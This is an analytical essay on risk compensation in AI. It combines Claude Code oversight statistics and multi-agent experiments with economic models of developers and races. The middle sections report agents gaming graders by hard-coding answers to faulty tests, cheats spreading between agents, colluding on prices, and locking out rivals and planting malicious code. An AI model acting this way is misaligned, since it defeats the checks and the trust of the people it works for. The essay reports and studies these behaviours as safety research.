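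Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that users shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. The interruptions suggest that many experienced users are still paying attention. But people who use a tool 750 times probably trusted it more to begin with, so the comparison may exaggerate how much experience changes habits.

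The longest turns also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so greater capability can't be the whole explanation. Users may have built up trust or tried more ambitious projects, and Anthropic was improving the product at the same time.

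Claude now writes most of the code at Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In October, Infobae reported from the company's securities filing that the share had passed 90% in September. An engineer can still choose the task and review the result, so these figures are a better measure of how much code Claude writes than of how many decisions it makes.

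A closer measure of delegation is the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads. According to Anthropic, Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic based the figure on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work.

None of this shows how much of the change is due to better alignment. A model needs less supervision if it writes better code or follows instructions more faithfully, and Anthropic's models improved at both. The reasons users gave for interrupting Claude Code suggest that capability mattered more. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

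Anthropic's approval system for Claude Code is a better test because the safeguard changed. In August 2026 the company announced that an automatic classifier would replace human approval by default for most individual and team subscribers. The classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of requests, many of them probably by reflex, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed.

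The company tested this with 1,053 paid programmers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a plainly dangerous command. The programmers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The programmers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

So a safety improvement did lead to more delegation, and Anthropic advertises longer unsupervised work as a benefit. The net effect on this kind of accident is probably still good. People missed 910 of the dangerous commands and the classifier missed 116, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for the classifier to let through more than people did. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the consequences. Anthropic also has a commercial interest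 in the result, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

The classifier is a separate safeguard, so even this case is weak evidence about whether people hand over more when the model itself is more obedient. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign users to equally capable models that differ in how faithfully they follow instructions, and record how much each group hands over.

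### Do agents that behave well alone behave well together?

Companies increasingly delegate to groups of agents that read and build on one another's work. Developers mostly test agents one at a time, which could mislead them if agents behave differently in groups. Vaid (2026) examined whether they do in 17 preregistered experiments, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

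Each agent received a programming problem with a test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code was bound to fail. The instructions forbade code tailored to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the fault. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer and pass the test. In the team experiments, agents could also open a file that showed their teammates' code and usually whether an automatic check had accepted it. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it played. About 16,000 of them ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

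Working alone, 7% of these agents cheated. Among agents in teams who saw that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The pattern held for other OpenAI models, though not equally strongly:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the file | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

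Agents in teams also cheated without an example to follow. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, so some of what looked like a group effect was a response to the grading rule.

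Catching the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, and that it also shows them a method that works when every honest attempt fails. The experiments support both explanations. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when the file marked it as accepted, but most still copied it when the file marked it as rejected.

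Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

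Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. This supports Christiano's side of the argument, since one model was aligned well enough to resist the pressure that changed the others. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, on one kind of task. Vaid also cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

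Cheating has spread in less artificial settings too. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematical problems. They had correctly solved 37 in about an hour when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, the exploit spread through their shared library, and the group used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure.

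Agents in such incidents may not have been well behaved to start with. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case where bad behaviour seems to have spread among agents through a message board. The agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

In all these cases the agents broke their instructions. Critch's argument depends on agents that follow their instructions and still produce a bad result together, and Anthropic found an example in a pricing game. Between three and eight agents sold the same product at the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Each seller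 got what it wanted, and better alignment with the sellers would not have helped the buyers.

The same researchers gave three agents conflicting orders to rewrite one program in three different languages. The agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began locking each other out and planting malicious code. With two older models, most runs either ended by force or reached no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, so newer models may be less likely to turn incompatible orders into lasting conflict. Even so, the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce.

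## Will a developer take more risk once AI is safer?

The programmers who let Claude Code run without approvals were deciding how closely to watch a finished product. The company that builds an AI system decides earlier how capable a system to release and how widely. If alignment research makes every possible system safer, the company can keep its plans and accept the lower risk, or it can release a more powerful system that it would otherwise have kept back. Rivals complicate this choice, so it is easier to begin with a developer that has none, though safety work can increase risk even in that case.

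### Seat belts and stock cars

Most research on risk compensation, which economists also call the Peltzman effect, concerns drivers. In the 1960s the US government began requiring carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would be 20% higher without them. Sam Peltzman's *The effects of automobile safety regulation* (1975) found no such benefit in the death statistics. He concluded that people had responded by driving more dangerously, and that the offset was "virtually complete". Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents.

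Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected Peltzman's data and model and the theory of driver behaviour behind them. Peltzman no longer defends the estimate. In the Chicago Booth Review interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called his own paper "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still believes drivers offset part of the benefit, and thinks the remaining debate is about how much.

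Pedestrians don't wear seat belts, so a seat-belt law can affect them only by changing how other people drive. If belted drivers become careless, more pedestrians should die. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) applied this test to the American states, which adopted their laws at different times from 1984 onwards. Seat belts saved the lives of people in cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among people outside them. Some earlier studies seemed to support Peltzman, which Cohen and Einav attributed to people being more likely to buckle up where accidents are likely. Seat-belt use and deaths can then rise together even if the belts cause none of the deaths.

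*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among vehicle occupants by 5–9%. Most of the analyses again showed no increase in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but three of the four that gave populous states more weight linked a move to stricter enforcement with more deaths outside cars.

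Racing drivers seem to compensate more. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) found strong evidence that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, became more reckless as their cars became safer. Sobel explained in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that NASCAR suits this kind of study because researchers can observe the same drivers on the same tracks in similar weather. On ordinary roads, differences in weather, laws and road conditions make accident rates hard to compare.

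A major NASCAR rule requiring drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, according to a passage quoted in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. But Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that the rule also led to more accidents and more danger to spectators and pit crews. Drivers therefore kept most of the benefit, while some of the added danger fell on people who had no say in how they drove. The offset was larger in Formula One, where *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

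NASCAR's managers also allowed more risk once racing was safer. After the driver Dale Earnhardt died in a crash, they introduced stricter rules on seats and belts, softer track barriers and head-and-neck restraints. They later loosened their control over how drivers drove. A spokesman told ABC News, in *The New NASCAR*, that drivers could now be more aggressive because of the earlier safety work. NASCAR is a closer parallel to an AI developer than a motorist is, because it is an organisation that openly decided to use a safety gain for something other than safety.

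Outside driving, people generally offset only a little of a safety measure's protection by taking more risk. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which testers stopped more than 4,500 pedestrians in Paris to ask for directions. Pedestrians came between 1 and 4 centimetres closer if the tester wore a mask. Masks still left people safer under the paper's pessimistic assumptions that a mask only halves the risk of infection and that people come 15 centimetres closer. Research on bicycle helmets is mixed. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, a study of Israeli drivers, cites one study that found no effect of helmets on cyclists' speed and another that found that men, but not women, rode faster with one on.

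Philip Trammell, the economist who separated direct from induced effects, concludes in *Notes on risk compensation* that compensation is probably only partial in most cases. He does not think the studies that failed to find compensation show that it is absent, because drivers would obviously take more care if seat belts were banned and every steering wheel had a spike pointing at the driver's chest. He also suspects that studies miss slow changes, since drivers need time to notice that their cars are safer and governments need time to adjust speed limits. This objection is weaker against Anderson and colleagues, who could follow the earliest strict laws for more than 30 years on average.

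### Trammell's model

Trammell wanted to know when compensation would be large, and built a simple model with AI as the example. People outside the company first do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable an AI it deploys and how widely. The AI either causes an existential catastrophe immediately or turns out to be safe. The probability of survival is

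P = exp(−C/S)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. More capability makes survival less likely and more safety work makes it more likely. C = 0 stands for the most capable system that carries no risk at all, so P is then 1.

The developer also has to value each outcome. Trammell sets the value of catastrophe at zero and the value of life without the risky AI at k. A positive k means the developer would rather do without the AI than suffer the catastrophe. He measures capability in units that each add one unit of value, so surviving with the AI is worth C + k. The developer chooses C to maximise its expected value:

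P × (C + k) = exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

A little more capability makes survival more valuable but less likely. At the best choice these effects balance, so the derivative with respect to C is zero:

exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0

The exponential is never zero, so the bracket must be. This gives C + k = S, or

C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, the formula gives a negative number, and the developer simply deploys nothing risky. If S is larger than k, putting the best choice back into the survival formula gives

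P = exp(−(1 − k/S))

As safety work increases, k/S shrinks and the probability of survival falls.

Suppose k = 1. When S = 1, the developer deploys nothing risky and survival is certain. When S = 2, it chooses C = 1 and the probability of survival drops to 0.61. When S = 4, it chooses C = 3 and the probability drops to 0.47. If C had stayed at 1, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 would have raised the probability from 0.61 to 0.78, which is the direct effect. The induced effect is almost twice as large, because the developer triples capability and lowers the probability from 0.78 to 0.47.

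The developer triples capability because it weighs percentage gains against percentage losses. When S doubles, each extra unit of capability reduces the chance of survival by half as large a percentage as before. The developer keeps adding capability until each unit also raises the value of surviving by half as large a percentage, which happens when C + k has doubled. Since k is fixed, C must more than double. Capability therefore grows faster than safety work, and risk rises because in this model it depends on the ratio between them.

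When k = 0, the developer considers life without AI as bad as catastrophe. Capability then grows exactly in step with safety work, and the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does. Safety work raises that chance only if k is negative, meaning the developer considers life without AI worse than catastrophe.

These percentages are not forecasts, and the model is more useful for showing the direction of the change than its size. The developer accepts a 39% chance of disaster because, with k = 1 and C = 1, surviving with the AI is worth twice as much to the developer as surviving without it.

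### Who loses when survival falls?

The developer in this example is not making a mistake, because its expected value rises from 1 to 1.21 and then to 1.89 as safety work increases, even though survival becomes less likely. The economist David Henderson similarly argues in Econlib that counting only deaths and injuries leaves out a benefit of safer cars, which is the time people save by driving faster.

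A catastrophe would also kill people who did not choose C. Suppose the public gains as much from the AI as the developer does but values life without it at 5 instead of 1. When S = 1, there is no risk and the public's expected value is 5. It falls to 0.61 × 6, or about 3.6, when S = 2, and is still only about 3.8 when S = 4. Safety research makes the developer better off but the public worse off, much as the head-and-neck restraint protected NASCAR drivers but endangered their pit crews.

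Trammell expects that, roughly speaking, people who work on AI capabilities mainly want amazing results within a few decades, while safety researchers also care about distant generations and so have more to lose. A reader of the essay doubted that the two groups' preferences differ much, and thought they mostly disagree about how large the risk is. Trammell accepted that this disagreement could matter more.

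### Air travel and the limits of capability

Trammell's airplane example makes the result less strange. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and even fewer people would die in plane crashes than do now. The first safety improvements made flying worthwhile, which made large numbers of crashes possible. Later improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight.

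Airlines had little to gain from taking more risk, so they did not cancel out the later safety improvements. Flying as recklessly as possible would save passengers a few minutes and perhaps some money. The basic model, however, assumes that a developer can always get more value from more capability. In practice, extra capability costs money, and its value at any given time is limited.

The simplest correction is to cap C. With k = 1 and a cap of 3, the developer behaves as before until S reaches 4. After that, it has all the capability it can use, so further safety work only makes that capability safer.

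| Safety work (S) | C without a cap | Survival without a cap | C with a cap of 3 | Survival with a cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

With the cap, the chance of survival falls and then rises, as it did in aviation. It never quite returns to 1, because the developer now deploys AI that carries at least a small risk. Reaching 99% would take about 300 units of safety work. But the public in the earlier example is already better off at S = 10 than it was at the start. Its expected value is 0.74 × 8, or about 5.9, compared with the 5 it assigned to life without AI. So safety work can lower the chance of survival and still leave the public better off, if the work continues far enough.

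A fixed cap makes the change too abrupt. Trammell thinks it is more realistic for the benefits of extra capability to shrink gradually, so that the developer always holds back a little out of caution. He writes that making planes 1% safer would probably make pilots slightly more careless, though not 1% more.

### What the result depends on

Compensation is strongest when people would be much less cautious if safety were no concern. Trammell thinks this explains much of the difference between racing and ordinary driving. Going slightly faster often makes a racing driver much more likely to win, but it gets a commuter to work only a minute earlier.

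His most extreme example is heroin. It is apparently more enjoyable than alcohol, but far fewer people use it, largely because it is so dangerous. If somebody made heroin exactly as safe as alcohol, it would probably become more popular than alcohol and eventually kill more people than alcohol does now. Heroin currently kills fewer people than alcohol, so making it safer would have increased heroin deaths.

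The result also depends on the formula for P. Under P = exp(−C/S), doubling safety work lets a developer deploy twice as much capability at the same risk. Trammell compares this to an improvement in carrot farming that makes carrots cheaper. A shopper may respond by buying more carrots and fewer potatoes. Similarly, a developer may respond to more safety work by deploying more capability and accepting a lower chance of survival.

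Some other formulas give the same result. With P = 1 − C²/S, for example, a developer with k = 0 always chooses a level of capability that gives a two-thirds chance of survival. But safety work may not help powerful systems as much as it does in these formulas. Suppose a developer with k = 1 can release either a modest AI, with C = 1 and a 90% chance of survival, or a powerful one, with C = 3 and a 40% chance. The modest AI has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the powerful one 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the developer releases the modest one.

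If research raises the powerful system's chance to 50%, its expected value rises to 2. The developer switches to it, and the chance of survival falls from 90% to 50%. If research instead raises the modest system's chance to 95%, the developer has no reason to switch, and everyone is safer. So a safety technique does the most harm when it makes a developer comfortable with a system it would otherwise have rejected.

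Trammell gives a reason to expect at least some of the harmful pattern. When capability C is zero, survival is already certain, so safety work can't improve it. The benefit of safety work therefore starts at zero and must grow as capability rises, at least over part of the range.

Trammell also considers a developer that misjudges the risk. Suppose it always believes that people have done twice as much safety work as they have. It then chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1, the true probability of survival is 0.37 when S = 1, 0.22 when S = 2 and 0.17 when S = 4. The developer takes far too much risk throughout, but more safety work still lowers the probability of survival, as it does when the developer judges the risk correctly.

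A developer may instead overrate only the latest advance. Suppose it correctly sees that S = 2, and a new technique then raises S to 3. If it recognises this, it chooses C = 2 and survival is 0.51. If it believes the technique has raised S to 4, it chooses C = 3 and survival is 0.37. Underrating the technique would have the opposite effect. The mask experiments support the idea that people respond to the risk they perceive. In a virtual-reality version with 64 participants, Aranguren and colleagues found that people came closest to masked characters when they thought the mask greatly reduced the risk. Those who thought it made no difference did not come measurably closer.

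Misjudgement is probably a bigger problem for AI than for cars. Tens of thousands of Americans die on the roads every year, so researchers can estimate how many lives seat belts save and correct one another, as they corrected Peltzman. AI developers have no comparable data on catastrophes because none has happened.

The result also depends on timing, because in Trammell's model the developer chooses C after the safety work is done. If outsiders unexpectedly did more safety work after the developer had committed to a choice of C, the developer would not compensate for it and the chance of survival would rise. Real developers take time to respond, and everyone is safer in the meantime. The model also leaves out the developer's own safety work. A company that saw outsiders making progress might cut its own safety budget, which would offset some of the benefit even if it never deployed anything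 more powerful.

### Are developers holding back?

The reader who told Trammell that developers were already going as fast as they could was disputing the assumption about caution, and thought that "meaningful restraint" might never come. In the capped example, developers would already be at C = 3, so more safety work would move them from the third row of the table towards the fifth, and survival would only rise.

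Trammell expected this to change, meaning that the cap in the example would rise. Suppose S = 10 and the cap is 3, so the developer deploys all it can use (C = 3) and survival is 0.74. A breakthrough then makes far more valuable and more dangerous systems possible, raising the cap to 20. The developer now chooses C = 9, below the cap, and survival falls to 0.41. Doubling safety work to S = 20 would have raised survival to 0.86 under the old cap, but under the new cap the developer responds by choosing C = 19, and survival falls slightly, to 0.39.

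Anthropic has shown some restraint since that exchange in 2024. It held back Claude Mythos Preview and then released Claude Fable 5, deploying more once deployment became safer, as Trammell's model predicts. But the delay lasted only two months, which suggests that caution reduced Anthropic's deployment only slightly. The danger was also mostly misuse, and no one thought that releasing the model might end the world.

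The reader's second argument applies if developers do become more cautious. When everyone is holding back, the greatest risk comes from whichever developer underestimates the danger and presses ahead. The reader thought that a lot of technical safety research helps people reach a common view of how dangerous AI is, which can reduce that risk. Such research would be valuable even where compensation is strongest.

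Trammell had already distinguished between making a system safer and finding out how dangerous it is, such as by testing it. Tests don't reduce the risk of adding capability, and they can lead an overconfident developer to choose less capability. He replied that if most safety research resembles testing, the worry that developers will compensate by taking more risk is just a reason to keep it that way. RLHF was different from testing because it changed the models themselves.

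## Does safer AI make rivals race harder or slow down?

Trammell's developer had no rivals. A company with rivals may lose its lead by being careful, and its caution won't help if a rival then causes a disaster. Economists and political scientists who have modeled such races disagree about whether better alignment makes them more dangerous, largely because they make different assumptions about what alignment research improves.

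*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus precautions, wins. The winner's level of precautions is the probability that its AI works; otherwise the AI causes a disaster. The teams' "enmity", e, measures how much they mind losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses precautions of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five such teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. Two teams with an enmity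 of 0.5 take full precautions.

### When competition uses up a safety gain

In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask whether breakthroughs in AI safety always lead to safer AI systems. Their model starts from a curve that gives the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk gets a more capable system if no disaster happens first.

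A breakthrough in alignment makes every level of performance safer. Each company can then build a more powerful system without taking more risk than before, and it has to expect its rivals to do the same. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager on the app, explains that this competition can cancel the whole safety gain, so that companies deploy systems just as risky as those they had before the breakthrough.

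This can't happen if companies have already reached what the group calls a performance boundary, where further performance would be prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety may already be there. As with the cap on capability in Trammell's model, a safety gain then simply reduces risk, so safety research is most reliably useful when companies are reckless. Research that also helped companies invent more powerful systems would push the boundary out. Modeling Cooperation expects companies to compensate somewhat in that case, but probably less than companies that had been holding back.

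Armstrong and colleagues' model has no term for the quality of alignment research, but adding one takes a small change and shows the same pattern in numbers. In this version, the two teams have an enmity of 1, and research multiplies the danger at any level of precautions by h, so the chance of disaster is h × (1 − precautions). The original model has h = 1, and better research means a smaller h.

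A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε. Let P be the chance that the winner's AI works. Winning is worth P to the team and losing is worth nothing, so the cut gains it εP. The cut also lowers the chance that the team's own AI works by hε. This matters only in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so the expected loss is hε/2. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives P = h/2. As h falls, the winner's AI becomes less likely to work, until the teams have no precautions left to cut.

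| Danger multiplier (h) | Precautions the teams choose | Chance of disaster if precautions had stayed at 0.5 | Actual chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.67 | 0 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 12.5% | 25% |

Research has to halve the danger before the teams are back where they started. After that, every improvement helps.

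Alignment research could instead reduce how much precautions slow a team down. If they slowed teams half as much, a team would gain half as much by skimping on them, and in this example both teams would take full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues make the related suggestion of steering research towards kinds of AI where taking risks gains a team little. The effect of alignment research on a race may therefore depend on whether it makes skimping on precautions less dangerous or lets teams take them with less delay.

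### Can the risk end up higher than before?

In the second and third rows of the table, safety research leaves everyone worse off. Modeling Cooperation considers this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". In the group's model, it happens only if the research improves safety at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. The table relies on similarly restrictive assumptions, namely that the research reduces the danger of all systems by the same proportion and that the highest score always wins. A real technique might work well on today's systems but badly on much stronger ones, which would give companies less reason to rush towards those.

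Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, take the possibility more seriously. Their preliminary draft describes two states competing for a military or political advantage. Losing is bad for a state, but a shared disaster is worse. A state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

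In one example, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster, and one state begins ahead. If each use of the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, neither state uses that version until it has mastered the technology. Between about 17% and 20%, the states use it if the laggard catches up. Below about 17%, both use it whether they are ahead, behind or level. Research that cut the danger from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. These thresholds depend on the numbers chosen for the example. For each level of danger, Stafford and colleagues report the safest outcome the two states could settle on.

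Safety research is more likely to help when rivals are more hostile to each other. Bitter enemies use the most powerful AI available even when it is quite dangerous, so making it safer lowers the risk without changing what they do. Friendlier rivals are still holding back, and a modest improvement in safety can tempt them to use a more powerful version.

Trager, Dafoe and Stafford worked on both models, so the difference in emphasis probably comes from how the models are set up. The states choose among very few versions, and a small improvement can make them switch from a fairly safe one to a much more dangerous one. Trammell's developer switched from a modest AI to a powerful one in the same way. Companies that can adjust their plans gradually have less reason to switch so abruptly. AI companies face both kinds of choice, since they can adjust how widely they release a model but must either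 start a large training run or not.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once, so nobody can slow down and see whether a rival does the same. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed whenever they like. A firm's speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (its maximum), and its capability is the sum of all its past development.

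A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. If g = 0.5, the firms can develop at half speed forever without danger. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance of this per year. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because systems above the threshold stay dangerous until the threshold rises to their level.

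A firm's profit rises at the proportional rate α with each extra unit of its own capability and falls at the rate β with each extra unit of its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance equally. If both race at full speed, their profits grow at α − β per year. If both pace themselves by advancing exactly as fast as the threshold, their profits grow at g(α − β) per year and the hazard is zero.

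The calculation is simplest if the hazard is the same however far above the threshold the firms go. Let r be the rate at which a firm discounts future profits. A profit that grows at rate x is then worth 1/(r − x) times its current level, and a constant hazard works like an addition to r. For two firms that start level at the threshold,

value of pacing = 1/(r − g(α − β))

value of racing = 1/(r + λ − (α − β))

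Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that both firms give up by pacing, and the left-hand side is the danger they avoid.

Suppose α − β = 0.10 and g = 0.5, so the cutoff is 0.05. With a hazard of 0.06, both firms do better by pacing. If alignment research halves the hazard to 0.03, the reason to pace disappears. If research also raises g to 0.8, the cutoff falls to 0.02 and pacing is again the better choice.

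Research that halves the hazard can lower or raise the chance of disaster, depending on what the firms were doing before. If two firms would have raced for ten years anyway, cutting the hazard from 0.06 to 0.03 lowers their chance of disaster from 45% to 26%. If they had been pacing and now start to race, their chance over those ten years rises from zero to 26%.

### Why both firms can prefer pacing and still race

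The condition determines which outcome is better for the firms, but not which one they end up with. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth at the rate (1 − g)α while its rival keeps advancing. If the rival never slows down, the firm will do so only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α, which is higher than (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is between these two cutoffs, each firm slows down if it expects the other to, and races otherwise.

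Fudenberg and Koh therefore find three regions. Adding α = 0.25, β = 0.15 and r = 0.15 to the example gives one case at low hazard, two in the middle and one at high hazard. The values are multiples of each firm's initial annual profit.

| Hazard (λ) | Safety speed (g) | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 10.0 | 9.1 | Pacing or racing |
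| 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 10.0 | 12.5 | Racing |
| 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 14.3 | 12.5 | Pacing or racing |
| 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 14.3 | 9.1 | Pacing |

In the middle region, firms could race for years although both would rather pace. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case where the leader slows to the safe speed and waits for a rival that races whatever happens. The leader gets a short period without danger but loses its lead, and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout. When the rival is willing to pace, slowing down first leads to permanent safety.

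More realistically, the hazard would grow as the firms get further above the threshold. Faster safety progress then also keeps racing firms closer to the threshold, which makes racing less dangerous and so more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the smaller profit advantage of racing outweighs this effect, as long as each further step above the threshold adds no more danger than the last. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, the firms may still race even when safety progresses at almost their maximum speed.

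Real alignment research probably changes both λ and g. A filter that catches half of the dangerous actions of a poorly understood system mainly lowers λ, the hazard of running ahead. A way to check each new generation of models before building the next mainly raises g, the speed at which companies can safely go. In the constant-hazard case, pacing depends on λ/(1 − g). If research halves λ from 0.06 to 0.03, pacing survives as long as the research also raises g from 0.5 to at least 0.7.

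The model also supports doing safety research early. Firms will wait for safety to catch up only if it isn't too far behind, because a long wait reduces profit and prolongs their exposure to danger. If the threshold is far below what the leader has already built, the leader keeps racing and accepts the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard and care only about their own profits. Firms would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to everyone else, and less readily if they underestimated the hazard.

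### How much of the gain survives?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the size of such effects for three equal companies. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. One company will win a large commercial prize, and arriving early improves a company's odds of winning. A catastrophe at any company destroys all three.

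Delay reduces danger in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. But a company that delays gets only part of the benefit and may lose the prize. With Gan's numbers, a company in the race accepts one more month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Three companies deciding together would accept it for a reduction of 0.25 points. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points.

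The racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint profits nearly halts capability research, limiting it to 0.06% of computing power. Under that rule, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%. If the rule could delay progress by at most a year, the chance would still be 47%.

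Gan then raises the share of computing power that every company must devote to safety from 5% to 25%. The racing companies respond by moving as much computing power as they can from serving customers to capability research, which now takes the remaining 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1%.

Making safety research more productive has a less regular effect:

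| Productivity of safety research | Share spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe if that share were 50% | Chance of catastrophe in the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times the baseline | 95% | 85.7% | 89.1% |
| Baseline | 50% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 1.25 times | 61% | 63.0% | 66.1% |
| 1.5 times | 78% | 51.1% | 59.1% |
| 2 times | 95% | 31.6% | 44.0% |

When safety research is unproductive, waiting achieves little and the companies race at the highest speed allowed. At the baseline, waiting achieves more, so they slow down. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's result that safety progress favours pacing. But as safety research improves further, a month's delay removes less danger, and the companies speed up again. Above the baseline, this extra speed offsets between 26% and 34% of the safety gain, but the chance of catastrophe still falls with each improvement in safety research.

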